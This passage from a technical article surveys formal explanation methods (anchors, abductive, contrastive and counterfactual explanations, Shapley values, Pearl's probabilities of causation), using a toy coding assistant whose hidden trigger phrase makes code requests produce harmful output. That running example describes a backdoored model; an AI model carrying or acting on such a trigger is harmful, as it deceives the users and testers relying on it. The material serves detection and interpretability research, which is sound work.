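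For the harmful output at (c=1, t=1, r=0), with the starting distribution as D, the three first-round candidates are "code request" (1.1% precision), "phrase present" (50%) and "cue absent" (0.5%). Adding "code request" to "phrase present" raises the precision to 100%, so the search returns the combination, which is also the AXp. Its coverage is only 0.5%.

### Why a high precision can mean little

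Anchors are much less informative about why an ordinary input was safe. At (1, 0, 0), the output is benign, and the only AXp is that the phrase and the cue are both absent. The table shows how several rules perform for the benign output under the starting distribution.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 99.4% | 100% |
| Request concerns code | 98.9% | 50% |
| Phrase absent | 99.9% | 99% |
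| Cue absent | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Phrase absent and cue absent | 100% | 98.9% |

At a threshold of 95%, the empty rule is an anchor, and no rule can have higher coverage, so the best explanation of the benign output is an empty list. The same empty list would explain the output at (0, 1, 0), an input that contains the trigger phrase and produces a benign output only because the request does not concern code.

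Empty anchors also occur in practice. Seldon warns in the documentation for its *Anchors* implementation that they can be typical for very imbalanced datasets, and it tells users who ask about them that this is expected behavior.

Requiring at least one condition would not solve the problem, because every rule in the table passes. "Request concerns code" passes as an anchor for the benign output even though code requests are nearly twice as likely as the average input to produce harm. The bandit procedure doesn't reliably pick out the phrase either, because the three one-condition rules differ by about one percentage point and any of them is acceptable with a tolerance of 0.1.

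If a behavior occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the empty rule predicts its absence with precision 1 − p. A rule that passes a threshold below 1 − p may be unrelated to what prevents the behavior. For a behavior that occurs once in a million inputs, the threshold would have to exceed 99.9999%. Confirming such a precision with 95% confidence would take about three million runs without a failure.

High precision is much more informative for the harmful output. Only 0.6% of inputs lead to harm, so inputs that satisfy a rule with 95% precision are far more likely than average to be harmful. But the search for such a rule has to start from a harmful input, which a tester may not have.

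### Tests of reported precision

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on data not used to build the models or the explanations. Across three types of model and three datasets, on income, repeat offending and loans, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, close to or above the 95% target, and average coverage from 1.1% to 28.6%. They also asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs, making a prediction only when very confident. On the income data, students who saw one anchor made predictions for 43% of cases and were right every time. Students who saw one explanation from LIME, which approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum of features, made predictions for 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time. After a second explanation, accuracy was similar, at 87% for anchors and 90% for LIME.

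Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked anchors against the whole feature space in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019). They trained small neural networks on the same three datasets, with weights and activations limited to −1 and 1, which allows a network to be written as a logical formula. They added the anchor's conditions to the formula and used a program to estimate how many inputs satisfied it. The anchor's precision, with every combination of feature values counted equally, is the share of these inputs that have the original output.

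For 300 inputs from each dataset, the anchor software reported an average precision of about 99%, but the precision found by counting was much lower. The table shows the average gap between the two in percentage points, first for all inputs that satisfy the anchor and then only for those that differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

| Dataset | Gap, all inputs | Gap, nearby inputs |
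|---|---|---|
| Income | 34 | 20 |
| Repeat offending | 25 | 21 |
| Loans | 13 | 8 |

Narodytska and colleagues concluded that the reported precisions were too optimistic. However, the software had estimated precision on combinations drawn from real data, and this difference in distribution alone can produce a gap. For example, "phrase absent" would predict a benign output with only 50% precision if all combinations counted equally. The original paper also reported good results on unused data, which suggests that much of the gap came from combinations that are rare in real data, although those results were for different models.

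Watson and colleagues found a smaller shortfall in 2021. They computed anchors for 100 inputs from a German credit dataset with a threshold of 90%, and 14 of the anchors fell below it. Their own method, LENS, met the threshold on all 100, but it tests every combination of features, so it cannot handle inputs with very many features. The anchor software ran with δ = 0.1, which allows each anchor a 10% chance of missing the threshold. If every anchor had exactly that chance, 14 or more misses in 100 would happen about one time in eight, so the result is only weak evidence that the software broke its statistical guarantee.

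Both tests used small models and tables of data, so the percentages may be very different for language models.

### The choice of neighborhood

The set of perturbed inputs around an instance is often called its neighborhood, and changing the neighborhood can change the explanation. For example, if the sample came from a product that people use only for code, "phrase present" would predict harm with 100% precision and would be an anchor by itself.

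For text, Seldon's software can replace words with an unknown-word token, with similar words, or with words that a small language model such as BERT predicts. The method of replacement may greatly affect the result, as in an example from Watson and colleagues. A model classified the shortened review "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. The anchor contained six of the seven words, but with LENS, which replaced words with the unknown-word token, either "choose" or "even" was enough by itself.

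These replacement methods are unlikely to insert a particular trigger phrase into a harmless prompt. If the sample contains neither the phrase nor any other cause of harm, every output is benign and every rule seems to have 100% precision. Drawing more samples from the same neighborhood would not reveal the trigger.

Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, measured the effect of the neighborhood on other explanation methods. They did not test anchors. For each feature they calculated two scores:

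- For sufficiency, they took nearby inputs with a different output and a different value of the feature, gave them the original value, and counted how many switched to the original output.
- For necessity, they took nearby inputs with the same output and the same value, changed the value, and counted how many switched to a different output.

They then compared these scores with how LIME, SHAP and DiCE rank the features. DiCE is a program that generates several counterfactual explanations for each input. The models were simple linear classifiers for three medical datasets.

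On the heart disease data, the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the sufficiency scores was 0.21 when the neighborhood contained only inputs with the same output as the original, and 0.62 when it contained only inputs with a different output. Across the datasets, replacing each method's standard neighborhood with its best one raised the average correlation by about 30% for SHAP, 33% for LIME and 150% for DiCE. LIME did best with equal numbers of same-output and different-output inputs, while SHAP and DiCE did best with only different-output inputs.

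### Probabilistic abductive explanations

Allowing exceptions in the definition of an AXp leads to nearly the same idea as an anchor. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of features S δ-relevant for an instance x if:

P(f(y) = f(x) | yᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S) ≥ δ.

Here each feature of y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the left side is the completion count that Bassan and colleagues use. This δ corresponds to an anchor's threshold τ, not to its error probability. If δ = 1, the set is sufficient in the strict sense. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) call sets that meet the threshold δ "probabilistic AXps" and use them to make explanations shorter.

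Allowing a few exceptions makes the computation harder in theory. To show that a set is not strictly sufficient, a program needs to find only one completion that changes the output. To show that a set is not 0.95-relevant, it has to establish that more than 5% of the completions change the output, which is a counting problem. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any δ of at least 0.5 and less than 1, deciding whether there is a δ-relevant set of at most a given size is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from the search through possible sets, and the PP part from the counting needed to check each one.

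Sampling largely solves the counting problem if we accept errors for sets whose share is very close to δ, but the search problem remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, even when such errors are allowed, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size unless P = NP, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all the features already achieves a factor of d, so in the worst case an efficient algorithm can guarantee little improvement over that.

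The deletion algorithm for AXps can also return unnecessary features when it is used to find anchors, because fixing another feature can lower the share of completions that keep the output. At (1, 0, 0), fixing only r = 0 leaves three benign completions out of four, or 75%. If we also fix c = 1, the share falls to 50%. Suppose δ = 0.7 and the algorithm tries the features in the order t, c, r. Freeing t while c and r stay fixed gives 50%, so the algorithm keeps t fixed. It then frees c, keeps r fixed, and returns {t, r}, although {r} is enough because t no longer has to be fixed once c is free.

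The problem is manageable for some simpler models, such as decision trees. Every input to a decision tree follows exactly one path, so a program can calculate the share by adding up the paths. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that deciding whether a small δ-relevant set exists is in NP for decision trees. Izza and colleagues compute sets from which no single feature can be dropped, which takes polynomial time for decision trees. A smaller set could still exist, because dropping two features together may work when dropping either one does not. This was uncommon in their experiments.

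### Are anchors sound enough to use?

Izza and colleagues argue that explanations from methods such as Anchors, LIME and SHAP should not be used in high-risk settings, because the same explanation can be consistent with two different outputs. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022), Amgoud and Ben-Naim traced this problem to incomplete data. They proved that when a method derives reasons from only part of the feature space, a reason for one output and a reason for a different output can both apply to the same input.

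Anchors can conflict in the three-feature model. "Phrase absent" is an anchor for benign outputs, with 99.9% precision, and "cue present" is an anchor for harmful outputs, with 100% precision. Both apply to a code request that contains the cue but not the phrase. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare, and suggest investigating further and perhaps raising the precision threshold. With a threshold of 99.95%, the only anchor for the benign output at (1, 0, 0) would be "phrase absent and cue absent", which would remove the conflict. But an investigator would have to know about the conflict to choose that threshold.

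The main argument for anchors is that they work on models that exact methods cannot handle. Amgoud and Ben-Naim themselves say that using incomplete data makes sense for complex models, because nobody can run them on every input. Ribeiro and colleagues explained outputs of a large image classifier and a translation system in a few seconds to a few minutes each, using only the models' inputs and outputs. One anchor exposed an obvious fault in a model that answers questions about pictures. For one photograph, the word "What" in a question was enough to make the model very likely to answer "dog", even when the question was "What floor is featured in this picture?"

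An anchor can correctly describe how often a model behaves a certain way, even though it does not guarantee that behavior. This makes it useful for estimating how often ordinary users will encounter harm.

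## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations: changes that flip an output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output, whereas AXps and anchors describe what keeps the output the same. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who is not eligible for a loan on an income of $20,000 but would have been on $35,000. Such a change could repair a harmful output or, if the original output is harmless, trigger a harmful one.

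### The nearest counterfactual

Many changes can flip an output, but most are too drastic to explain it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) therefore proposed looking for the smallest change that flips the output. They wanted to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and get better ones in future.

Let f(x) be the model's numerical score for the input x, let y′ be the desired score, and let d be a measure of distance between inputs. The method searches for the input x′ that minimizes

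λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large if the new score is far from the desired one, and the second is large if the new input is far from the original. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. To calculate d, it divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature usually varies, and adds the results. For a model that returns only a class, the problem is to minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

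This distance would not work for the coding assistant. The trigger phrase is absent from 99% of inputs, so its median absolute deviation, which the distance divides by, is zero. We can count the changed features instead. The input (c=1, t=1, r=0) then has two nearest counterfactuals, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), each one change away. These are also the nearest counterfactuals for (1, 1, 1), but each is two changes away.

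An adversarial example meets the same definition if it is the closest input with a different output. The nearest counterfactual for an image may therefore differ from it only by slight changes to a few pixels, which would mean little to a person. The method also treats a counterfactual as another input to the same model, whereas Pearl's causal counterfactuals require a model of how the variables affect one another.

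### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation (CXp) lists the features to change but not their new values. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define it in a way that amounts to the following. A set of features S is a CXp for the instance v if

there is an x in F such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i not in S, and f(x) ≠ f(v),

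and no smaller part of S meets this condition. The definition of an AXp begins with "for all x", whereas this one begins with "there is an x". A CXp therefore guarantees that some change to its features flips the output, but other changes to the same features may not.

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) illustrates the difference with a model that decides on university applications. The model rejects an applicant who has a low test score and a medium grade average and who failed both the essay and the interview. One CXp consists of the grade average and the essay. The model would have accepted the applicant if they had high grades and had passed the essay, but it would still have rejected them if they had passed the essay with low grades.

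This problem cannot arise when every feature has only two values, because each feature can then change in only one way. Because a CXp is minimal, every feature in it has to change, since otherwise a smaller set would be enough. For the coding assistant, changing all the features in a CXp and no others always flips the output.

The gap can be very large for text. If each sentence of a prompt is a feature, a single sentence may be a CXp for a harmful output just because someone could replace it with an instruction to refuse. Amgoud and Cooper call CXps useless to people when features have more than two values, because a CXp does not specify the change. This seems too harsh, since a program that finds a CXp normally also finds an input with a different output, and can report both.

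### How AXps and CXps determine each other

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved that the AXps of an output are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. Their proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults.

Every AXp shares at least one feature with every CXp. Otherwise, we could flip the output by changing the features in the CXp while keeping every feature in the AXp fixed, which contradicts the AXp's guarantee. Conversely, any set that contains at least one feature from every CXp is sufficient, because the features outside it contain no complete CXp and changing them cannot flip the output.

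The table shows both kinds of explanation for four inputs to the coding assistant.

| Input (c, t, r) | Output | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | harmful | {c, t} | {c}, {t} |
| (1, 1, 1) | harmful | {c, t}, {r} | {c, r}, {t, r} |
| (1, 0, 0) | benign | {t, r} | {t}, {r} |
| (0, 0, 0) | benign | {c, r}, {t, r} | {r}, {c, t} |

At (1, 1, 0), the CXps are {c} and {t}. A set must contain both c and t to hit them, so the AXp is {c, t}. At (1, 1, 1), the CXps are {c, r} and {t, r}. The minimal sets that hit both are {r} and {c, t}, which are the two AXps. Conversely, a set that hits both of these AXps must contain r and either c or t, which gives the two CXps.

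Both CXps at (1, 1, 1) contain r, so every repair must remove the second cue. The AXp {c, t} alone does not show this. For the benign inputs, the CXps are the minimal changes that would cause harm. At (0, 0, 0), one such change is to add the second cue, and the other is to turn the input into a code request with the phrase.

A program can also use the duality to list every explanation. It picks a minimal set of features that includes at least one from each CXp found so far, then tests whether the set is sufficient. If so, the set is an AXp. Otherwise, the program uses the counterexample to find a new CXp. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues say theirs was the first method for listing all AXps.

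### When a single feature is necessary

A feature i is locally necessary if it belongs to every AXp. The investigator tested this by deleting the phrase alone. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that one check is enough to determine whether i is locally necessary. Let R be the set of all features except i.

- If some AXp does not contain i, it is part of R. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so R is sufficient.
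- If R is sufficient, we can remove features from it until it is minimal. The result is an AXp that does not contain i.

An AXp without feature i therefore exists exactly when R, the set of all other features, is sufficient. R is insufficient exactly when changing i alone can flip the output. So i is in every AXp if and only if it forms a CXp by itself. If a feature has many possible values, the check has to cover all of them. Deleting a word, for example, tests only one alternative.

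Some outputs, such as the harmful one at (1, 1, 1), have no locally necessary features. Huang, Cooper and colleagues give another example, a model with four two-valued features that outputs 1 if at least two of the first three equal 1. When all four equal 1, the AXps are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. No feature is in all of them, so changing any one feature leaves the output the same. Changing one feature at a time therefore doesn't distinguish the first three features from feature 4, which the model ignores.

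Changing one feature at a time therefore cannot distinguish a cause that has a backup from a feature that does nothing. To tell them apart, we have to know whether the feature belongs to at least one AXp, which can be much harder to determine. Huang, Cooper and colleagues showed this for common monotonic models, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the output. Testing local necessity in these models takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature belongs to any AXp is NP-hard.

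### Why some researchers call CXps "necessary reasons"

Darwiche and Ji call CXps "necessary reasons". They start from the complete reason for an output, a formula that combines all the output's AXps. At (1, 1, 1), the complete reason is "(c and t) or r", which is equivalent to "(c or r) and (t or r)". Each bracket in the second version corresponds to a CXp, and the complete reason stays true only if at least one feature in each bracket keeps its value.

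If every feature in a CXp changes, either the output changes or the model gives the same output for a different reason. Here, two inputs get an output for the same reason if the values they share are enough to guarantee that output. The rejected applicant's grades and essay are therefore a necessary reason. If both changed, to low grades and a passed essay, the applicant would still be rejected, but for a different reason, because the unchanged test score and interview result do not guarantee rejection by themselves.

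A behavior can occur at one input without the condition that is a necessary reason for it at another. At (1, 1, 0), {t} is a necessary reason for harm, but (1, 0, 1) is harmful without the phrase. The two inputs share only c = 1, which does not guarantee harm, so by Darwiche and Ji's definition the second is harmful for a different reason.

The term also has an older meaning. *On the Reasons Behind Decisions*, by Darwiche and Hirth, defines the necessary reason as the values that every AXp contains, provided those values are sufficient by themselves. By this definition, the necessary reason at (1, 1, 0) is "c = 1 and t = 1", and there is none at (1, 1, 1).

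### Counterfactuals that hold for many inputs

Finding one altered input that gets a different output does not tell us which other changes would also flip the output. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues start from a theory by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which "if A had been true, B would have been true" means that B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. If we treat inputs as worlds and measure distance by the number of changed features, a full explanation must include every closest input with a different output. At (1, 0, 0), these are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the explanation is "if t or r had been 1, the output would have been harmful".

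There may be a huge number of closest inputs. The paper therefore introduces the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which consists of three things: a set of features S to change, an input y that has the new values, and a set D of other features that must stay as they were. The input y differs from v only on S. The guarantee is:

for all x in F: if xᵢ = yᵢ for every i in S, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in D, then f(x) ≠ f(v).

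The definition thus combines the two earlier patterns. There has to be a suitable y and D, as for a CXp, but the output must then differ for all inputs that match them, as for an AXp. S must also be minimal. A program can find such an explanation in three steps:

1. Find a CXp, S, and an input y that changes only S and gets a different output.
2. Find an AXp for y that contains all of S. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that there always is one.
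3. Let D be the features in this AXp that are not in S.

One of their examples corresponds to adding the phrase to the input (1, 0, 0), which gives (1, 1, 0). The AXp for this new input is {c, t}, so D = {c}. The explanation is that adding the phrase causes harm if the request still concerns code, whether or not the second cue is present. Adding the second cue instead of the phrase causes harm whatever the other features are, so D is empty.

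The same method improves the investigator's result at (1, 1, 0). Removing the phrase gives (1, 0, 0), whose AXp is {t, r}, so D = {r}. The explanation is that removing the phrase makes the output benign if the second cue stays absent, whether or not the request concerns code. The original experiment did not reveal the condition about the second cue.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. They used ensembles of decision trees and small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The table compares the method with three programs that each return a single altered input. The averages for these programs include only the cases where they succeeded.

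| Method | Features changed, trees | Features changed, networks | Success rate, trees | Success rate, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive counterfactuals | 1.97 | 2.06 | 100% | 100% |
| DiCE | 2.31 | 2.08 | 99.97% | 100% |
| Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 9.84 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 20.59 | 20.12 | 92.2% | 89.4% |

Wachter and colleagues' method does badly here partly because it minimizes the total size of the changes rather than the number of features changed. Many of its changes were also unnecessary. When Ignatiev and colleagues computed an AXp for each altered input the method returned, the AXp left out at least one changed feature in 99% of cases for trees and 83% for networks.

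The median time for a conjunctive counterfactual was 0.5 seconds for trees and less than 0.1 seconds for networks. Listing all the closest inputs was much slower. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this only for trees, and 428 of the 3,755 runs did not finish within five minutes. One completed run found 17,697 closest inputs.

The guarantees were much broader for trees than for networks. For trees, an average of 58% of the features could take any value without affecting the new output, compared with 17% for networks. For networks, 22% of the explanations covered only a single input. Choosing a y further from the boundary between outputs lowered that share to 12% and raised the average share of features that could take any value to 22%. Even for networks this small, a guaranteed counterfactual often applies to few inputs besides the one it was computed for.

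### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties that a method for generating counterfactual explanations might have, such as always returning an explanation or using only values from the original input. They prove which properties are compatible and find five types of explanation. "Necessary" types identify values whose absence changes the output, and "sufficient" types identify values whose presence changes it. The last column of the table applies the definitions to the harmful output at (1, 1, 0) and lists only the smallest explanations.

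| Type | What it guarantees | At (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Every input that lacks any of these values gets a different output | none |
| Local necessary | Changing all these values of the original input, in any way, flips the output | {c=1}, {t=1} |
| Global sufficient | Every input with these values gets a different output | {c=0, r=0}, {t=0, r=0} |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, but using only values that the original input lacks | none |
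| Credulous sufficient | Giving the original input these new values flips the output | {c=0}, {t=0} |

Removing the phrase is a credulous sufficient reason for the output to change. A global sufficient reason must also include the absence of the second cue. The second cue is already absent from the original input, so its absence cannot count as a new value, and there is therefore no sceptical sufficient reason.

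Amgoud and Cooper prove that nearly all existing methods, including those that look for the nearest counterfactual, produce credulous sufficient reasons. These are the weakest type, but at least one always exists. By contrast, no method can always return an explanation while also using only values from the original input and guaranteeing that every change to those values flips the output.

One example is a model that suggests outings. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading. A hot day would change the suggestion to the beach, but a mild day would not. Replacing reading with skiing would change the suggestion to the mountains, but replacing it with climbing would not. Changing both features doesn't always change the suggestion either, so this output has no local necessary reason.

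The stronger types are also harder to check. For a model written as a known logical formula with binary features, checking a proposed local necessary or credulous sufficient reason takes linear time. Checking any of the other three is co-NP-complete, because their guarantees cover the whole feature space.

### Do importance scores find necessary or sufficient features?

SHAP's importance scores are based on Shapley values from game theory. To compute them, we reveal the input's feature values one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average these changes over all orders. The table gives the Shapley values for two harmful inputs under the starting distribution, with harmful outputs counted as 1 and benign outputs as 0.

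| Input | c | t | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.74 | −0.001 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

At (1, 1, 0), c and t are both locally necessary, but t scores 0.74 and c scores 0.25 because the phrase is rare and code requests are common. At (1, 1, 1), r scores 0.58 but is not locally necessary. No threshold can separate necessary from unnecessary features, because r's score falls between the other two. The scores do not identify sufficient features either, since r is sufficient by itself, while t has a higher score at (1, 1, 0) and is not sufficient there.

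The scores can still be a useful guide. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues report a strong correlation between CXps and SHAP's explanations in their experiments. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues reached a less favorable result on income and credit data in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021). They tested necessity by searching for counterfactuals that changed only the top-ranked features, and sufficiency by keeping those features fixed and changing the others. The top features according to LIME and SHAP were often neither necessary nor sufficient.

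*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both properties for models with numerical outputs. The definitions use the model's average output when some features stay fixed and the others take random values from a chosen distribution:

- A set S is ε-sufficient if fixing S gives an average within ε of the original output.
- A set S is ε-necessary if fixing everything except S gives an average within ε of the baseline, which is the average when no features are fixed.

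S is necessary in this sense only if randomizing it removes nearly all the information that the input gave about the output, so being able to flip the output is not enough. At (1, 1, 1), the baseline is 0.6%, the overall rate of harm. Randomizing t and r while c stays fixed gives a rate of 1.1%, so {t, r} is necessary with ε = 0.01. Randomizing c and r while t stays fixed gives 50%, so {c, r} is not necessary, although both sets are CXps. The rate stays high in the second case because half of all requests concern code, so a random value of c often restores the harmful combination.

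A small sufficient set may miss important features. At (1, 1, 1), {r} is sufficient but not necessary, because c and t still guarantee harm when r is random. The paper proposes searching for a small set that scores well on a weighted average of sufficiency and necessity. Here, {t, r} meets both criteria. That set is more informative than either AXp for someone who wants to know which parts of the input to remove, but it depends on the distribution and has no guarantee for individual inputs.

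### Can language models state their own counterfactuals?

A simple way to get a counterfactual from a language model is to ask for one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the answers are correct. They gave seven models short descriptions of people or houses and asked for a yes-or-no prediction about income, house price or heart disease. Each of the three datasets contained every combination of values for two to four features, or between 1,600 and 1,936 inputs. The researchers could find the true nearest counterfactual for each prediction by running the model on every input.

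They then asked each model to revise the input so that it would make the opposite prediction, and tested the revised input in a new conversation. When the prompt did not ask for a small change, nearly all the revisions flipped the prediction, including an average of 97% on the income data. But the changes were usually much larger than necessary, and only 2.9% of answers across all models and datasets were a nearest counterfactual. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive enough to flip the prediction, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases.

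When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. The success rate on the income data fell to 36%. The share of answers that were a nearest counterfactual rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Unstable predictions were not the main cause, because 91% of one model's failed revisions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. Difficulty measuring distance cannot explain all the failures, since o3 always identified the closest of four options in a separate test. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a DeepSeek model, they found no explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer. Instructing the model to make such predictions raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. All seven models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do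 better.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates for minimal edits to ordinary text. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text to reverse its own judgment and classified the edited version. The table shows how often the judgment changed for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three types of prompt.

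| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama | 20% | 89% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct answer.

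With one type of prompt, the model had to list the words responsible for its judgment and then change only those. This raised the success rate over the basic prompt in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in the other 9, including every case with a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters or more. The edits were usually smaller and closer to the human annotations, so they may have looked more convincing even where they succeeded less often.

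The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A model can reverse its judgment of a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", which requires knowledge of what the words mean but little knowledge of its own decision process. Finding the nearest counterfactual for the income prediction requires identifying the exact age or level of education at which the model's own answer would change. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how similar the edited text was to the original, not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

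A hidden trigger is more like the income task, because the meaning of the trigger phrase may not suggest that it affects the output. Testing a model's stated counterfactual takes only one more run, but a successful test shows only that this change flips the output. Other changes might also flip it.

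## Causal measures of necessity

Deleting the trigger phrase and rerunning the model is a version of the but-for test. Lawyers use this test to decide whether an act caused a harm, by asking whether the harm would have happened without the act. The phrase passes at (c=1, t=1, r=0), but that result concerns a single input. Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation extend the test to a population of cases by measuring how often a condition would pass it.

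### Three probabilities of causation

Pearl defined the three probabilities in 1999, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) worked out what can be learned about them from data. Let X = 1 if the suspected cause is present and Y = 1 if the outcome occurs. For each case, let Y₁ be the outcome that would follow if we set X to 1, and Y₀ the outcome if we set X to 0.

- The probability of necessity is PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Among cases with both the cause and the outcome, it is the share in which the outcome would not have occurred without the cause.
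- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among cases with neither, it is the share in which adding the cause would have produced the outcome.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0). It is the share of all cases in which the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it.

For the coding assistant, let X be the trigger phrase and Y a harmful output. Under the starting distribution, 5,005 inputs per million contain the phrase and produce a harmful output. Deleting the phrase makes the output benign for the 4,995 that lack the second cue, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 4,995/5,005, or about 0.998.

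To find PS, we take the 989,010 inputs per million that have no phrase and get a benign output. Adding the phrase would cause harm in the half that concern code, so PS = 0.5. The phrase determines the outcome whenever c = 1 and r = 0, so PNS = 0.5 × 0.999, or about 0.50.

### Why data usually give only bounds

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Suppose that in a randomized trial, half the patients given the drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The trial would give these results if the drug did nothing, in which case PN for recovery is 0. It would also give them if the drug cured everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and kept everyone else ill, in which case PN is 1.

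Tian and Pearl derived the tightest possible bounds for several kinds of data. If nothing affects both the cause and the outcome, as in a randomized trial, then

PN ≥ 1 − P(Y = 1 | X = 0) / P(Y = 1 | X = 1).

The fraction is the inverse of the relative risk, which is how many times more common the outcome is with the cause than without it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees that PN is above 0.5, before holding someone responsible. If the cause also never prevents the outcome, an assumption called monotonicity, PN equals its lower bound.

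Combining a trial with records of what people chose for themselves can reveal more than either alone. In an invented example, a man dies after taking a drug, and the manufacturer faces a lawsuit. In a trial, 1.6% of patients who took the drug died, compared with 1.4% of those who didn't. Outside the trial, where half the patients chose the drug, 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users died.

The non-users who died therefore make up 1.4% of all patients outside the trial. According to the trial, 1.4% of patients would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users account for all of those deaths, so every user who died would have survived without the drug, and PN is 1. Calculated from the trial alone, PN would have been 0.125.

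Estimating such bounds requires a lot of data. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a recommendation of about 1,300 experimental and 1,300 observational records for each group of people. Knowledge of how the variables affect one another can narrow the bounds, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a way to use that knowledge even when it is incomplete.

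With a deterministic model, we can observe the output both with and without the phrase, so we can measure PN by counting. We collect prompts that contain the phrase and produce harmful outputs, delete the phrase from each, and record what fraction of the new outputs are benign.

Someone with only the assistant's logs could also estimate PN closely in this example. The harm rate is 50.05% with the phrase and 0.1% without it, which puts PN between 0.998 and 1 if the phrase is independent of the other features. The person would have to assume or establish that independence separately.

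### How PN differs from recall

The table compares the three probabilities with recall, the share of harmful outputs for which the condition was present.

| Condition | PN | PS | PNS | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code request (c = 1) | 0.909 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.917 |
| Trigger phrase (t = 1) | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.835 |
| Second cue (r = 1) | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.167 |

The phrase has a PN of 0.998 but a recall of only 0.835, because PN covers only the 5,005 harmful cases that had the phrase, while recall also includes the 990 that did not. The difference is much larger for the second cue, which has a PN of 0.995 even though five out of six harmful outputs occur without it.

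Despite its name, PN is not the probability that every harmful output requires the condition (B → T). Two conditions can both have a PN above 99% even though harm occurs without either one.

Multiplying PN by recall gives the share of all harmful outputs that would become benign if an operator removed the condition. For the phrase, this is 0.998 × 0.835, or about 83%. For the second cue, it is about 17%, so an operator who filtered out that cue because of its high PN would still leave most of the harmful outputs.

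Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, explain why PN tends to be high when the outcome is rare. Any other condition that is enough to cause a rare outcome must itself be rare, so it is unlikely to be present in the same case by coincidence. Assuming monotonicity and no common causes, they prove a bound equivalent to

PN ≥ 1 − P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 1 | X = 1).

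For the trigger phrase, the bound is 1 − 0.006/0.5005, or about 0.988. In one of their examples, an outcome has a probability of one in a trillion overall and 1% when the cause is present. PS is then about 1%, but PN is within one ten-billionth of 1.

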